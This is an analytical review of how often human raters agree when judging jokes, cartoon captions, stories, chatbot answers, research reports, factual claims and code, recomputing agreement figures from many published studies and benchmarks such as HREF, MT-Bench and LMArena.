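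Both figures are possible if the researchers squared the two shares of the vote and added them. That formula works for a large readership, but in a panel of five, one in five of the comparisons it counts is between an expert and themselves. A 4–1 vote therefore gives 68% agreement instead of 60%. Without those self-matches, agreement would be 71.6% for the distant pairs and 59.6% for the close ones.

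| Measure | Top caption against 1,000th | 30th against 300th |
|---|---|---|
| Published agreement | 77.28% | 67.68% |
| Agreement without self-matches | 71.6% | 59.6% |
| Split implied by the published figure | 87:13 | 80:20 |
| Split implied without self-matches | 83:17 | 72:28 |
| Published Fleiss' κ | 0.364 | 0.230 |
| Average expert chose the higher-ranked caption | 78% | 61.6% |
| Majority of experts chose the higher-ranked caption | 84% | 66% |

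The κ values don't settle which set of percentages is right. With two possible answers, raw agreement of 59.6% allows a κ of at most 0.19, below the published 0.230. The published percentages don't fit much better. Together with the κ values, they imply chance agreement of 64% for the distant pairs and 58% for the close ones. Recording each choice as "higher-ranked" or "lower-ranked" would give about 66% and 53%, which roughly matches for the distant pairs but not for the close ones.

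The size of the fall is less uncertain than the level, since it is about 10 points by one calculation and 12 by the other. But with only 50 pairs at each distance, a measured fall of 12 points could reflect a true fall of anywhere from about 2 to 22 points.

The splits in the table are also rough because the experts may agree more on some pairs of captions than on others. They would agree 59.6% of the time if they split 4–1 on 49 pairs and 3–2 on one, or if they were unanimous on 16 pairs, split 4–1 on one and split 3–2 on 33.

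Even the "distant" captions rank fairly high in the contest. More than 6,000 people enter each week, so the 1,000th caption is still in the top sixth. Readers might agree more often when comparing a winner with a caption from the bottom half, but nobody tested this.

The last two rows of the table show that the experts sometimes disagreed with the public as a group. If the experts had judged independently, each with a 78% chance of agreeing with the public ranking on every distant pair, the majority would have agreed with it on about 93% of those pairs. The majority agreed on 84%, preferring the lower-ranked caption in 8 of the 50 pairs. Among the close pairs, the majority preferred the lower-ranked caption in 17 of 50. Some of the experts' apparent errors against the public ranking therefore reflect agreement among the experts.

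### When neither caption is funny

An earlier caption study had far more pairs but allowed more kinds of answer. *Humor in Collective Discourse* (Radev, Stent and colleagues, 2015) tested whether simple automatic methods could find funny captions among the thousands submitted. In different entries for one cartoon, a minotaur in a bar asks the bartender to put off his wife, Theseus or the bank Merrill Lynch. The methods picked captions that were, for example, typical of the entries, negative in mood or about people. The researchers compared these captions with one another, with the editors' three finalists, and with deliberately unfunny captions from two blogs.

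Seven crowd workers judged each pair of captions. They could say the first was funnier, the second was funnier, both were funny or neither was. One caption led by at least four votes in 5,594 of the 15,154 pairs (36.9%).

Radev and colleagues compare this with 12.5%, the rate expected from random voting without ties. When seven votes are divided between two options, a lead of four or more requires a 6–1 or 7–0 split, which 16 of the 128 possible sequences give. But the workers could also answer "both" or "neither", and votes for those answers shrink the lead. If the workers had picked at random among all four answers, a lead of four or more would have occurred only 5.7% of the time. The result is about three times the first baseline and more than six times the second.

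The choice of baseline matters even more for smaller leads. One caption led by at least three votes in 54% of pairs. That is only nine points above the 45% expected from coin tosses, but three times the 18% expected from random choices among four answers.

The extra answers also hide some agreement. If all seven workers say that neither caption is funny, they agree completely, but the lead is zero, just as it is when three prefer one caption, three prefer the other and one calls a tie. The 63% of pairs without a lead of four must include both kinds, and the published leads don't show how many there are of each. For the same reason, the 36.9% can't be converted into a preference split. A split of about 72:28 on every pair would have produced that figure if every worker had been forced to choose a caption, but workers could also call a tie or say that neither was funny.

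A forced choice between two captions makes people pick one even if they find both hopeless. This could lower agreement on jokes in particular, because people seem to agree more about which jokes fail than about which ones work. *We Are Humor Beings* (2015) collected funniness ratings for thousands of illustrated scenes made by crowd workers, about half of them meant to be funny. People agreed more about the scenes that were clearly not funny than about the funny ones.

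To measure how far people share a sense of humour, researchers could ask them which caption in each pair is funnier and whether they find either one funny. Answers to the second question would show which disagreements are about jokes that somebody liked.

### Two jokes that are both funny

*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) used only pairs in which both jokes were funny, which avoided the problem of failed jokes. Nine language models had written jokes from the same prompts for a tournament judged by AI. Three people then compared 90 pairs of these jokes, based on 75 news headlines, without knowing which models had written them, and could call a tie. Krippendorff's α was 0.416 for all three annotators and ranged from 0.334 to 0.446 between any two.

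The meaning of the α of 0.416 depends on how the researchers labelled the votes, and they describe the labels as the winning model. If they recorded each vote as the name of one of the nine models, chance agreement calculated over the whole set would be only about 11% to 15%, because different pairs involve different models. But only two models compete in each pair, so if three people each tossed a coin for every pair, any two of them would still agree about half the time. Their α would be between 0.41 and 0.44, about the same as the published value.

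If the labels instead meant "first joke" and "second joke", an α of 0.416 would correspond to raw agreement of about 71%, ignoring ties. The tournament's results support this reading. Two AI judges agreed on 82.9% of its comparisons, with an α of 0.658, which is possible only if chance agreement was 50%. Ajayi and Mitra may have treated the human votes the same way, but until that is certain, the α of 0.416 is weak evidence of shared taste.

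Even when both jokes in a pair are funny, one can be much funnier than the other. The researchers matched models from different levels of their leaderboard in 32 of the 90 pairs, and models from the same level in 28. The strongest model won 84% of its contests in the tournament and the weakest about 6%, so some of the 90 pairs may have been fairly one-sided. Separate agreement figures for the 32 and the 28 would repeat the caption experts' test with jokes instead of captions.

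### Recognising a joke and grading it

In many humour datasets, people first judge whether a text is a joke, and only then how funny it is. For *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (2018), Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues put 27,282 Spanish tweets on a website, including one whose writer hates being bipolar because it's so cool. About 1,300 volunteers said whether tweets were meant to be humorous. Those who answered yes for a tweet then rated it from 1 (not funny) to 5 (excellent) by choosing an emoji.

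The annotators' agreement (α) on whether a tweet was humorous was 0.57. About two thirds of the answers were no, so this α corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 81%. Their α for how funny a tweet was came to only 0.16, which Castro and colleagues call closer to random annotation.

Careless volunteers explain little of this. The website began with three tweets whose answers were obvious, and the researchers discarded the work of people who got them wrong, which raised both values of α by only about 0.02. Among the eleven most active volunteers, who supplied nearly half of the answers, α was 0.63 for recognising humour and 0.26 for grading it. Practice may have made them more consistent, or people willing to read thousands of tweets may have more in common than the general public.

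If these grading values are treated as correlations between two people's scores, two volunteers would prefer the same tweet roughly 55% of the time, and two of the most active volunteers roughly 58%. Both estimates are probably a little low, because α also falls when people differ in how generously they score.

The way the corpus was built explains part of the contrast between the two questions. Some tweets came from accounts known for humour and the rest from a random sample of Spanish-language tweets, so many were easy to classify. Only people who had already judged a tweet humorous graded how funny it was, and they gave humorous tweets an average of 1.35 out of 5. Scores bunched so near the bottom of the scale tend to lower α.

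A reader can be wrong about whether a writer meant to be funny, but how funny the result is depends partly on the reader. Researchers can narrow the gap between how far people agree when recognising humour and when grading it by giving annotators a definition to apply, as *D-HUMOR* (2025) did with memes. Its trained annotators had written guidelines and expert supervision.

| Material | Is the humour there? | How much of it? |
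|---|---|---|
| Spanish tweets, all volunteers | α = 0.57 | α = 0.16 |
| Spanish tweets, eleven most active volunteers | α = 0.63 | α = 0.26 |
| Memes, trained annotators | κ = 0.70 (dark humour) | κ = 0.59 (its intensity) |

The annotators agreed about as well on whom a meme was aimed at (κ = 0.72) as on whether its humour was dark. But the intensity of dark humour is different from funniness, since two people can agree that a joke about death is extremely dark and still disagree about whether it is funny.

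*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) collects agreement figures from many earlier studies, and its examples show the same contrast. Trained coders identifying parody in television scenes reached an α of 0.82, while annotators in a 2021 study who judged how much of a laugh a text would get reached only 0.12. These studies used different people and material, so the size of the difference means little, but its direction matches the result for the tweets.

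*On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) reports higher agreement about funniness, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. In that study, 20 people gave 5,600 ratings, from 1 to 5, to cartoon captions by seven automatic methods. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, so a single value for 20 must involve some averaging or a different version of the statistic. The methods also varied in quality, with average ratings from 2.20 to 3.54, which may have raised agreement, as it may have for the Arabic poems.

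Whether something counts as a joke depends on how many people must say it is one. In the 2019 successor to the Spanish corpus, which *Predicting the Humorousness of Tweets Using Gaussian Process Preference Learning* (2020) describes, a tweet counted as humorous only if it had at least five answers and at least three of them were funniness ratings. In *HUMORCHAIN*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) required only two of five annotators to judge an image caption humorous, because they wanted to keep a wide variety of humour.

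Suppose that 30% of people find a caption humorous. A random group of five annotators would label it humorous 47% of the time if the label requires at least two votes, and 16% of the time if it requires at least three. A dataset built with the two-vote rule will therefore contain many captions labeled humorous that most people don't find humorous, and we should expect some disagreement about which of two such captions is funnier.

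### Professional joke writers

Toplyn and Amir (2026), in *JEST*, recruited seven television joke writers with more than 120 years of combined experience. Because their work depends on predicting laughs, such writers might grade jokes more consistently than volunteers on a website. They scored 80 two-sentence texts from 0 to 3. In one, a company sells pyjamas that look like office clothes, so people who get fired can go straight back to bed. In another, parents want healthier school lunches, and the second sentence merely expresses agreement.

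Toplyn and Amir asked the writers how funny typical American adults would find each text, not how funny they found it themselves. This should have reduced the effect of personal taste, because all seven were trying to predict the same audience's reaction. Toplyn and Amir also chose texts ranging from no joke at all to a very good one, which makes agreement easier.

Still, α for the seven writers was 0.40. Some were much stricter than others, with average scores from 0.35 to 1.74, and all seven gave the same score to only 20% of the texts. Rank correlations, which ignore strictness, averaged 0.50 between two writers and ranged from 0.24 to 0.77. A correlation of 0.50 suggests that two of these writers would pick the same text as funnier about 67% of the time. That estimate is for pairs of texts drawn from the whole set, and many of those pairs would contain a real joke and an ordinary remark.

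The official scores use only three of the seven writers, and α for those three was 0.68. Toplyn and Amir chose them because their scores were spread most evenly across the scale. They also wanted to favour more generous raters, since people would not enjoy talking to a chatbot that rarely laughed at their jokes. But these three also agreed most with one another, so choosing them in effect selected for agreement.

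The average of all seven writers' ratings had a reliability of 0.82, which implies about 0.39 for a single writer. Three writers picked at random from such a group would have a panel reliability of about 0.66, but the chosen three had 0.87. A panel of three other comedy writers would probably be closer to 0.66. Toplyn and Amir acknowledge that a different group might give somewhat different ratings, and they don't present theirs as an objective truth about funniness.

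Agreement about originality was even lower. In *Navigating the Joke Space*, Amir, Ngo and colleagues (2026) had three professional comedians rate 400 AI-written jokes and the 80 texts from *JEST* for originality and funniness. Spangher, Ho and colleagues report κ = 0.19 for the comedians' agreement on the originality of a joke's premise.

In the same study, an automatic measure of originality correlated at 0.40 with the comedians' ratings, so it accounted for 16% of their variation. Amir and colleagues describe this as 82% of the variation that anyone could predict, given how much the raters agreed. The predictable part would then be about 19.5% of the total, which is consistent with the value above.

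A κ of 0.19 for originality measures agreement about whether a joke is new, so it doesn't show how often comedians agree about which joke is funnier. Comedians judge whether a premise is new by comparing it with the similar jokes they have heard, and no two comedians have heard the same ones. An old joke can also get a bigger laugh than an original one.

### What a contest ranking measures

The caption rankings come from ratings of single captions. An algorithm chose which captions to show voters, who marked each one "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny". A caption's rank reflects its average score among the people who rated it.

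An average can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose "unfunny" counts as 0, "somewhat funny" as 1 and "funny" as 2. A mild pun that every voter rates "somewhat funny" averages 1, and so does a strange caption that half the voters rate "funny" and half "unfunny", so the two would rank equally.

The average rating can also be stable when individual ratings vary. *We Are Humor Beings* split each scene's raters into two groups and compared the groups' ratings. The groups agreed more as they got larger, though the gains became smaller. A caption ranking based on many voters should be dependable for the same reason.

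When Zhou and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o examples of caption pairs and explanations of the jokes, it matched the crowd's ranking in 67% of comparisons between top captions and those ranked around 1,000th. After they trained it on rankings from other contests, it matched 82%, slightly more than the average expert. The crowd's average taste is evidently consistent enough for a model to learn it from past votes. However, Zhou and colleagues warn that these preferences are subjective and belong to a particular group, such as readers of *The New Yorker*.

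Mankoff, who created the contest, matched the public ranking more often than any of the other experts. He chose the higher-ranked caption in 85% of the distant pairs and 68% of the close ones, so he disagreed with the voters on nearly a third of the close pairs. Those choices are mistakes if we treat the ranking as the truth, but they could just as well be an experienced editor's preferences.

The magazine's editors choose three finalists from more than 5,000 entries, and readers vote for the winner. Radev and colleagues' crowd workers, who had no part in either step, put the finalists in the same order on average. Averaged across all its rivals, the official winner's lead was 1.78 votes out of seven, the runner-up's was 1.54 and the third-placed caption's was 0.89.

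These leads are modest. If no worker had called a tie, the winner would have had about 63% of the votes. Captions that a program had picked for their negative mood led by 0.70 votes on average, not far behind the editors' third choice. The deliberately unfunny captions from the two blogs trailed the captions they were compared with by less than a tenth of a vote.

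## Creative requests beside other requests, judged under one procedure

The figures for stories, poems and jokes come from studies with different raters, instructions and statistics, so they are hard to compare with figures for other kinds of request, such as computer code. A fairer test uses the same raters, instructions and statistic for several kinds of request. Few researchers have done this. In the best example, people agreed roughly as often on creative requests as on requests in general.

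Two chatbots can differ widely in quality on one kind of request and only slightly on another, even when both kinds are judged under the same procedure. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming, 67% on poetry and 53% on film recommendations. If people agreed more about these two models' code than about their poems, the wider quality gap in the code could explain it.

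### Eleven kinds of request

Lyu and colleagues built HREF from eleven kinds of request. For each of 438 requests, they collected responses from four models and paired each response with one from the same baseline model, Llama 3.1 405B. Two of the four responses were longer than the baseline's and two were shorter. Four screened raters judged each of the 1,752 pairs, each taking about three minutes per pair.

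| Kind of request | Example | Leave-one-out agreement | Equivalent preference split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | Do tomatoes contain MSG? | 59.5% | 68:32 |
| Brainstorming | What to look for when buying a car | 62.6% | 71:29 |
| Multi-document synthesis | Judging from reviews whether a restaurant suits a date | 62.8% | 71:29 |
| Summaries | One sentence on a historical passage | 63.4% | 72:28 |
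| Generation | A poem about tacos | 66.3% | 74:26 |
| Classification | Whether a poem's title sounds childish or mature | 69.8% | 77:23 |
| Rewriting | Putting a sentence into the active voice | 69.9% | 77:23 |
| Fact checking | The five most cited AI papers of 2022 | 71.0% | 78:22 |
| Closed questions | A question about a supplied passage | 71.9% | 79:21 |
| Extraction | Listing the sizes of ticks given in a text | 73.8% | 80:20 |
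| Numerical reasoning | The rise in sales from January to February | 74.3% | 80:20 |

The last column gives the preference split that would produce each figure if readers divided in the same proportions on every pair of that kind and nobody called a tie.

Agreement about generation, the category that includes poems, was close to the 67.0% average for all pairs. Raters agreed more about generation than about open questions, brainstorming or summaries, even though the instructions allowed for personal taste. One item on their checklist was which response they preferred on aesthetic grounds, and its example was preferring one poem to another.

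The exact order of the categories is uncertain. They average about 160 pairs each, so the margin of error is roughly six points either side, and probably more because four pairs share each request. Lyu and colleagues also tested a program that chose responses at random, which matched the raters 41% of the time on closed questions and 55% on generation, though its true rate should be almost the same for both. Generation's seven-point lead over open questions and its eight-point deficit to numerical reasoning could therefore both be due to chance.

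The difference between broader groups of tasks is more dependable. Lyu and colleagues say that good responses to open questions, brainstorming, summaries and multi-document synthesis can differ in content, detail and tone. Agreement averages 62% on those four tasks, and 72% on the four they describe as easy to verify: closed questions, extraction, classification and numerical reasoning. Agreement on generation falls between these two averages.

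### Why factual questions can divide people more than poems

People agreed least about questions that have a correct answer, such as whether tomatoes contain MSG. If both models answer correctly, raters have to choose on some other basis, such as length. On open questions, always choosing the shorter response matched the raters 61.6% of the time, slightly more often than one rater matched the others, while always choosing the longer response matched them 33.3% of the time. Most raters evidently preferred a short answer to a simple question, but a sizeable minority liked the extra detail.

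Length made no such difference for generation, where both rules matched the raters about 49% of the time. A general preference for longer or shorter pieces therefore does not explain the raters' agreement there.

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) also found little agreement on open questions. Four computer science undergraduates, with clear guidelines and unlimited time, assessed answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. They judged five qualities, including reasoning and writing style, for four pairings of models. Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 and averaged about 0.06, lower than the κ of 0.21 among Gurung and Lapata's readers of fiction.

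The students' low agreement allows only a rough comparison, because they assessed separate qualities and never said which answer was better overall. But it does show that agreement can also be low outside creative writing. Zhao, Rush and Goyal add that platforms can't use agreement to screen out careless voters on such questions, because thoughtful people also disagree about them.

### How far the generation figure applies to creative writing

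The generation category covers any request to produce new text, so it includes practical pieces such as letters and advertisements as well as poems and stories. People may agree more about whether a letter achieves its purpose than about which of two poems is better. Agreement on the poems and stories alone could be well below 66.3%, or above it, but there would be too few pairs to measure it precisely.

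The 32 models are also old, with the newest dating from 2024, and many were weak. They included Dolly, an early open model. On a larger set of requests, an automatic judge gave Dolly's 12-billion-parameter version a win rate of 2.8% against the baseline for generation, compared with 51.4% for Mistral Large. Pairs with a Dolly response would usually have been easy to judge.

Wide gaps like that raise agreement, as they did in the caption experiment. If poems by current models are closer in quality than those in HREF, people would probably agree about them less often. The same could be true of answers to factual questions, so newer models might lower agreement in every category without much changing how the categories rank.

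HREF is still better evidence on this question than HelpSteer3's similar κ values for general requests and code, because Lyu and colleagues kept all four judgments of every pair.

### Reports about law and reports about the arts

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, studied one kind of text across different subjects. They collected judgments on 5,651 pairs of research reports, which are long documents that an AI system writes after searching for information. Three experts from a group of sixteen, all with at least a master's degree, judged each pair. They had to choose one report without knowing which system had written each.

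Before starting, each expert had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. Under the guidelines, experts had to read both reports in full and were advised to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. When the criteria conflicted, they had to put answering the question first, followed by usefulness, completeness and coherence.

| Subject of the reports | Fleiss' κ | Raw agreement | All three experts agree |
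|---|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% | 63% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% | 61% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% | 53% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% | 51% |
| All subjects | 0.428 | 71% | 58% |

Lv and colleagues published all the κ values, but gave percentages only for all subjects combined. The table's percentages for single subjects come from the forced-choice formula, which is safe to use here because it gives the published overall κ exactly (2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.428).

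Experts agreed more about law than about the arts, but the gap of 0.155 in κ is only about eight percentage points of raw agreement. The gap is probably too large to be chance unless one of the subjects had very few pairs. The 95% interval for the overall κ is ±0.016, so a subject with 300 pairs would have a margin of about ±0.07.

The experts were judging how well reports about the arts answered a question, not comparing works of art. A report on a painter's influence, for example, can leave out an important exhibition or get a date wrong. The low κ for the arts is evidence that the subject can affect agreement even when the criteria stay the same, but it doesn't measure how often the same experts would choose the same poem.

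Lv and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that law and science are more verifiable, while the arts and daily life are inherently subjective. That is plausible, but the difference in quality between the two reports in a pair may also have varied by subject. The researchers discarded reports with obvious errors and kept only the two best for each question, so most pairs should have been fairly close in quality, though they may have been closer for the arts than for law.

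The quality checks could also have narrowed the difference between subjects. Lv and colleagues flagged for review any batch of judgments with a κ below 0.4, and the arts average is below that. If reviewers sent more arts pairs back for new judgments, agreement about the arts would have risen more than agreement about law.

Lv and colleagues treat the overall raw agreement of 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well a model trained on these labels can do. But the limit depends on how experts' votes split on each pair. If every pair split experts 83:17, a model that always picked the experts' favourite would match the majority vote of three experts about 92% of the time.

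### Public arenas

Far more people compare creative writing on public websites than in research studies. The best-known site is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for the first, the second, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. Visitors had cast about two million votes by October 2024. When Chiang and colleagues sorted an earlier set of prompts into 600 topics, poetry writing was one of the largest, at 1.1% of the total.

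These votes are enough to rank the models, since each model takes part in thousands of contests. We can't use them to measure how often people agree, because that requires a second person to judge the same two responses, and each conversation gets only one vote. Two visitors may both ask for a poem about autumn, but they will see different poems, usually by different models.

Chiang and colleagues obtained second opinions on a small sample of conversations, 160 comparing GPT-4 Turbo with Llama 2 13B and 160 comparing it with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two graduate students judged each set, checking facts with a search engine.

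| Who agreed with whom | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor and first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Visitor and second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

These percentages look high partly because GPT-4 Turbo was so much better than its rivals. One expert preferred it to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 82.5% of conversations and the other in 89.4%. At those rates, they would have agreed 76% of the time by chance. Their 79.4% agreement gives a κ of only about 0.15 if choices are recorded by model, but 0.59 if they are recorded by position.

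If neither expert called a tie, the published percentages imply that both preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 121 conversations, both preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo in 6, and they disagreed in 33. The experts therefore agreed in only 6 of the 39 conversations where at least one of them preferred the weaker model's answer.

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts without a single correct answer, and most of the extra disagreement between experts and visitors to factual errors that visitors missed. They don't report agreement separately for creative prompts. A second opinion is also weaker for these prompts because the expert may lack context. A visitor who asks for a birthday poem knows the friend who will receive it, while an expert has only the prompt, so they could choose different poems even if they have the same taste in poetry.

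### MT-Bench

MT-Bench comes closer to a direct comparison, because several people judged the same responses to questions of different kinds. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Ten were writing tasks, ten were roleplay, and the rest covered reasoning, mathematics, coding, extracting information, science and the humanities. One writing task asked for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asked the model to rewrite the post with every sentence starting with the letter A.

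Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. Raw agreement between two people was 63% for first answers and 67% for follow-ups when ties counted as a separate verdict. Without ties, it was 81% and 82%.

The 81% is the figure that Zheng and colleagues emphasise, but it leaves out many of the disagreements. Their results for first answers appear to cover 721 pairs of votes, of which 479 contain no tie. If so, the votes divide roughly as follows:

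| Two people's verdicts on the same pair of answers | Pairs of votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the same answer | 388 | 54% |
| Both call a tie | 66 | 9% |
| One chooses an answer, the other calls a tie | 176 | 24% |
| They choose opposite answers | 91 | 13% |

About two thirds of the disagreements were between someone who had a preference and someone who didn't. Outright contradictions were much less common.

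Zheng and colleagues don't report human agreement separately for writing and roleplay. They do report how often each model won in each category, and how often GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave the same verdict when they swapped the order of two similar answers. Its verdict stayed the same for 42% of writing questions, 68% of roleplay and 86% of mathematics and coding, but only 36% of humanities questions. These figures measure GPT-4's consistency with itself, so they are weak evidence about how far people agree. As in HREF, though, open-ended factual questions were at least as hard to judge as creative ones.

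Splitting the human votes by category would not give a very precise answer. An eighth of the 721 pairs of votes is about 90, so agreement for writing alone would have a margin of error of about ten points. Combining writing with roleplay would reduce the margin to about seven.

The procedure also varied between categories. People could see a reference solution for some questions, including mathematics and reasoning, but had none for a travel blog. These solutions would have helped them agree about which answer was right. When someone's choice differed from GPT-4's, the website showed them GPT-4's explanation, and people were willing to change their choice in 34% of those cases. Any changes that went into the final data would have brought people's votes closer together.

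### Ties and acceptable answers on LMArena

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) studied the arena's subjective requests in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*. From a public release of LMArena votes, they selected English prompts that called for creativity or concerned everyday situations and did not depend on technical accuracy. They removed votes for "both are bad", leaving 10,794 comparisons. Creative writing and literature was the largest group, with 1,979 comparisons.

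Visitors called a tie in 21% of these comparisons and chose a winner in the rest. Two annotators then looked at a random sample of 50 and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases. This suggests visitors were mostly choosing between two adequate answers.

The sample can't measure how often people agree, because the annotators didn't say which answer they preferred. Two stories can both be acceptable even if nearly everyone likes the same one better. Removing the "both are bad" votes also made acceptable answers more common in the sample. With only 50 comparisons, the true rate could be from about 81% to 97%.

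It is also unclear whether 21% is a high rate of ties. HREF's raters called a tie in only 4.9% of judgments, but they were paid, and they judged different models. A better comparison would be the tie rate on coding or mathematics prompts from the same release of LMArena votes, with "both are bad" votes also removed.

Jia and colleagues conclude that people have no unified preferences on subjective requests. Their main evidence is a set of possible reasons for each choice, suggested by GPT-4o after it read both answers. The researchers could not separate the reasons for preferring the winners from the reasons for preferring the losers. Detail was a reason to prefer an answer in some comparisons, and brevity was in others.

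That pattern can arise even when people agree. If every reader wants a detailed plot outline and a short wedding toast, detail will win one comparison and brevity the other. To separate differences between people from differences between requests, researchers need several people's votes on the same pair.

### Twenty-five votes on each pair

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides those votes. Its researchers chose 50 open-ended prompts from a collection of real requests and gathered 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers. The wider collection includes requests for a metaphor about time and a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. The data could give a far better estimate of agreement than judgments from a panel of three.

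The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is low when votes concentrate on one option and high when they spread across several. Entropy was mostly towards the high end, and on some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. They concluded that people often disagree about which answer is better.

High entropy can exaggerate that disagreement, because raters also said whether their preference was strong or weak. If all 25 raters prefer the first metaphor, about half strongly and half weakly, entropy is about 1 bit. Entropy is also about 1 bit if about half strongly prefer the first metaphor and the rest strongly prefer the second. Raw agreement on which metaphor is better would be 100% in the first case and about 48% in the second.

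The answers may also have been unusually hard to choose between. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. For the motto, two models from the same family produced identical text. Readers could split evenly over two versions of "time is a river" even if they had much the same taste in metaphors.

Every prompt in the set is open-ended, so even a precise agreement figure would lack a comparison with factual or coding requests. If such requests were added, with the same raters and the same number of votes, researchers could directly compare agreement on poems with agreement on factual answers, using pairs of models that are equally far apart on each kind of request.

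## Separate studies of factual, coding and safety comparisons

Most comparisons between agreement on creative writing and agreement on facts, code or safety have to rely on separate studies. In many of the studies of facts, code or safety, raters label one claim, program or answer at a time, while readers of fiction usually choose between two texts. When raters did choose between two answers, agreement ranged from 62% on ordinary chatbot replies to 94% on pairs selected because one answer was objectively better.

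### Checking one claim at a time

The best-known older figure comes from *FEVER* (2018), a dataset of claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia. Five people labelled each of 7,506 claims, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.68. The regular annotators found only 72% of the evidence found by others who searched the whole of Wikipedia with no time limit, so some of the disagreement probably came from incomplete searches. For *ViFactCheck* (2024), three annotators relabelled 726 claims about Vietnamese news without seeing the earlier labels, and κ was 0.83. Among the story panels, only the most one-sided comparison had a higher value (0.85).

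People agree much less about harder claims. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), κ was 0.24 among lay people who judged medical claims and 0.22 among people with biomedical expertise, close to the 0.21 for Gurung and Lapata's readers, who compared chapters of novels. The lay group's combined verdicts matched the expert group's much better, with a κ of 0.65. As with poems, a panel can be fairly reliable even when its members often disagree.

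Doctors agree more often when they check a single fact against the relevant document, but they still disagree on some. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors checked facts from AI-written conclusions against published research reviews, taking about six minutes per fact. They labelled each fact as supported, not supported or contradicted, and agreed on 69% of 129 facts (κ = 0.52).

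Professional fact-checkers also disagree with each other. According to a compilation by Spangher, Ho and colleagues, Allen and colleagues (2021) found a κ of 0.38 among three fact-checkers who rated 207 articles, and Lim (2018) found 0.52 between two fact-checking outlets. An article can contain both accurate and misleading claims, so people who agree about each claim may still disagree about the article.

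### Is it correct, and does it matter?

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows that a single agreement statistic can mislead for factual judgments. Pairs of scientists judged 908 points from reviews of papers in the *Nature* family of journals. They agreed on whether a point was correct 85.8% of the time, but κ was only 0.28. κ was low because the scientists called most of the points correct (about 89%, as the two figures imply).

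The study also reports a Gwet's AC1 of 0.82. AC1 corrects for chance agreement, and its estimate of chance agreement falls when one answer dominates. On Landis and Koch's scale, 0.82 is "almost perfect" agreement, although the same judgments are only "fair" by the other measure.

The scientists also rated how significant each point was, choosing from three possible answers, and agreed 59.9% of the time. Their raw agreement was much higher on correctness than on significance, but their κ was slightly lower (0.28 against 0.31). Comparing a factual κ with a creative κ can mislead in the same way, because factual labels are often lopsided, while the answers in a shuffled choice between two stories are not.

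### Choosing between answers when one is worse

Choosing between a good answer and a faulty one is closer to the task in the story studies. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of response pairs in which one response objectively follows the instruction better. Two of its researchers, who had not helped build the pairs, both judged the same 80 pairs and agreed on 94%. The 95% confidence interval is 86% to 97% because the sample is so small.

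The researchers compare this with MT-Bench's 63%, which counts ties as a separate verdict. Without ties, agreement on MT-Bench is 81%, but dropping them removes many of the close pairs, so a fair estimate of the gap would be between 13 and 31 points.

People agree less when an answer's errors are hard to find. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had a model write two long factual answers to each question, then added errors to one by hand. Three non-expert annotators compared each pair. They called a tie 18% of the time. When they chose, they picked the answer without the added errors 77% of the time, so they preferred the faulty answer in about 19% of all judgments.

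If every error were equally hard to spot, two annotators who both made a choice would agree only 64% of the time. They would agree more often if some errors were harder to spot than others. Findeis and colleagues suggest that annotators can easily miss one false statement among many and judge the writing instead, even though one answer is demonstrably worse.

More time doesn't always solve this problem. Experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three research reports, and their agreement was 55%. That is barely above the 50% expected by chance if it counts pairs of reports placed in the same order, but well above the 17% expected by chance if it counts identical rankings of all three.

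High agreement doesn't prove that a question has a correct answer, since a shared protocol or education can produce just as much agreement. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators made 100 comparisons using a detailed protocol and four possible answers, two of them ties. They were unanimous on 70, and κ was 0.71. The researchers conclude that the task is "objectively decidable" and not a matter of taste. Yet Chakrabarty and colleagues' trained writers reached a similar κ, 0.67, when judging which of two pieces of fiction was better written.

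### Programs that work and programs people like

Tests can often show whether a program works without any human judgment. Despite its title, *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) labels 3,868 pairs of programs for correctness by running test cases, and 3,358 for efficiency by counting the instructions a processor carries out. Findeis and colleagues likewise paired known solutions to 310 programming problems with AI-written ones that had failed. Such labels can be very accurate, but they don't measure how far people agree.

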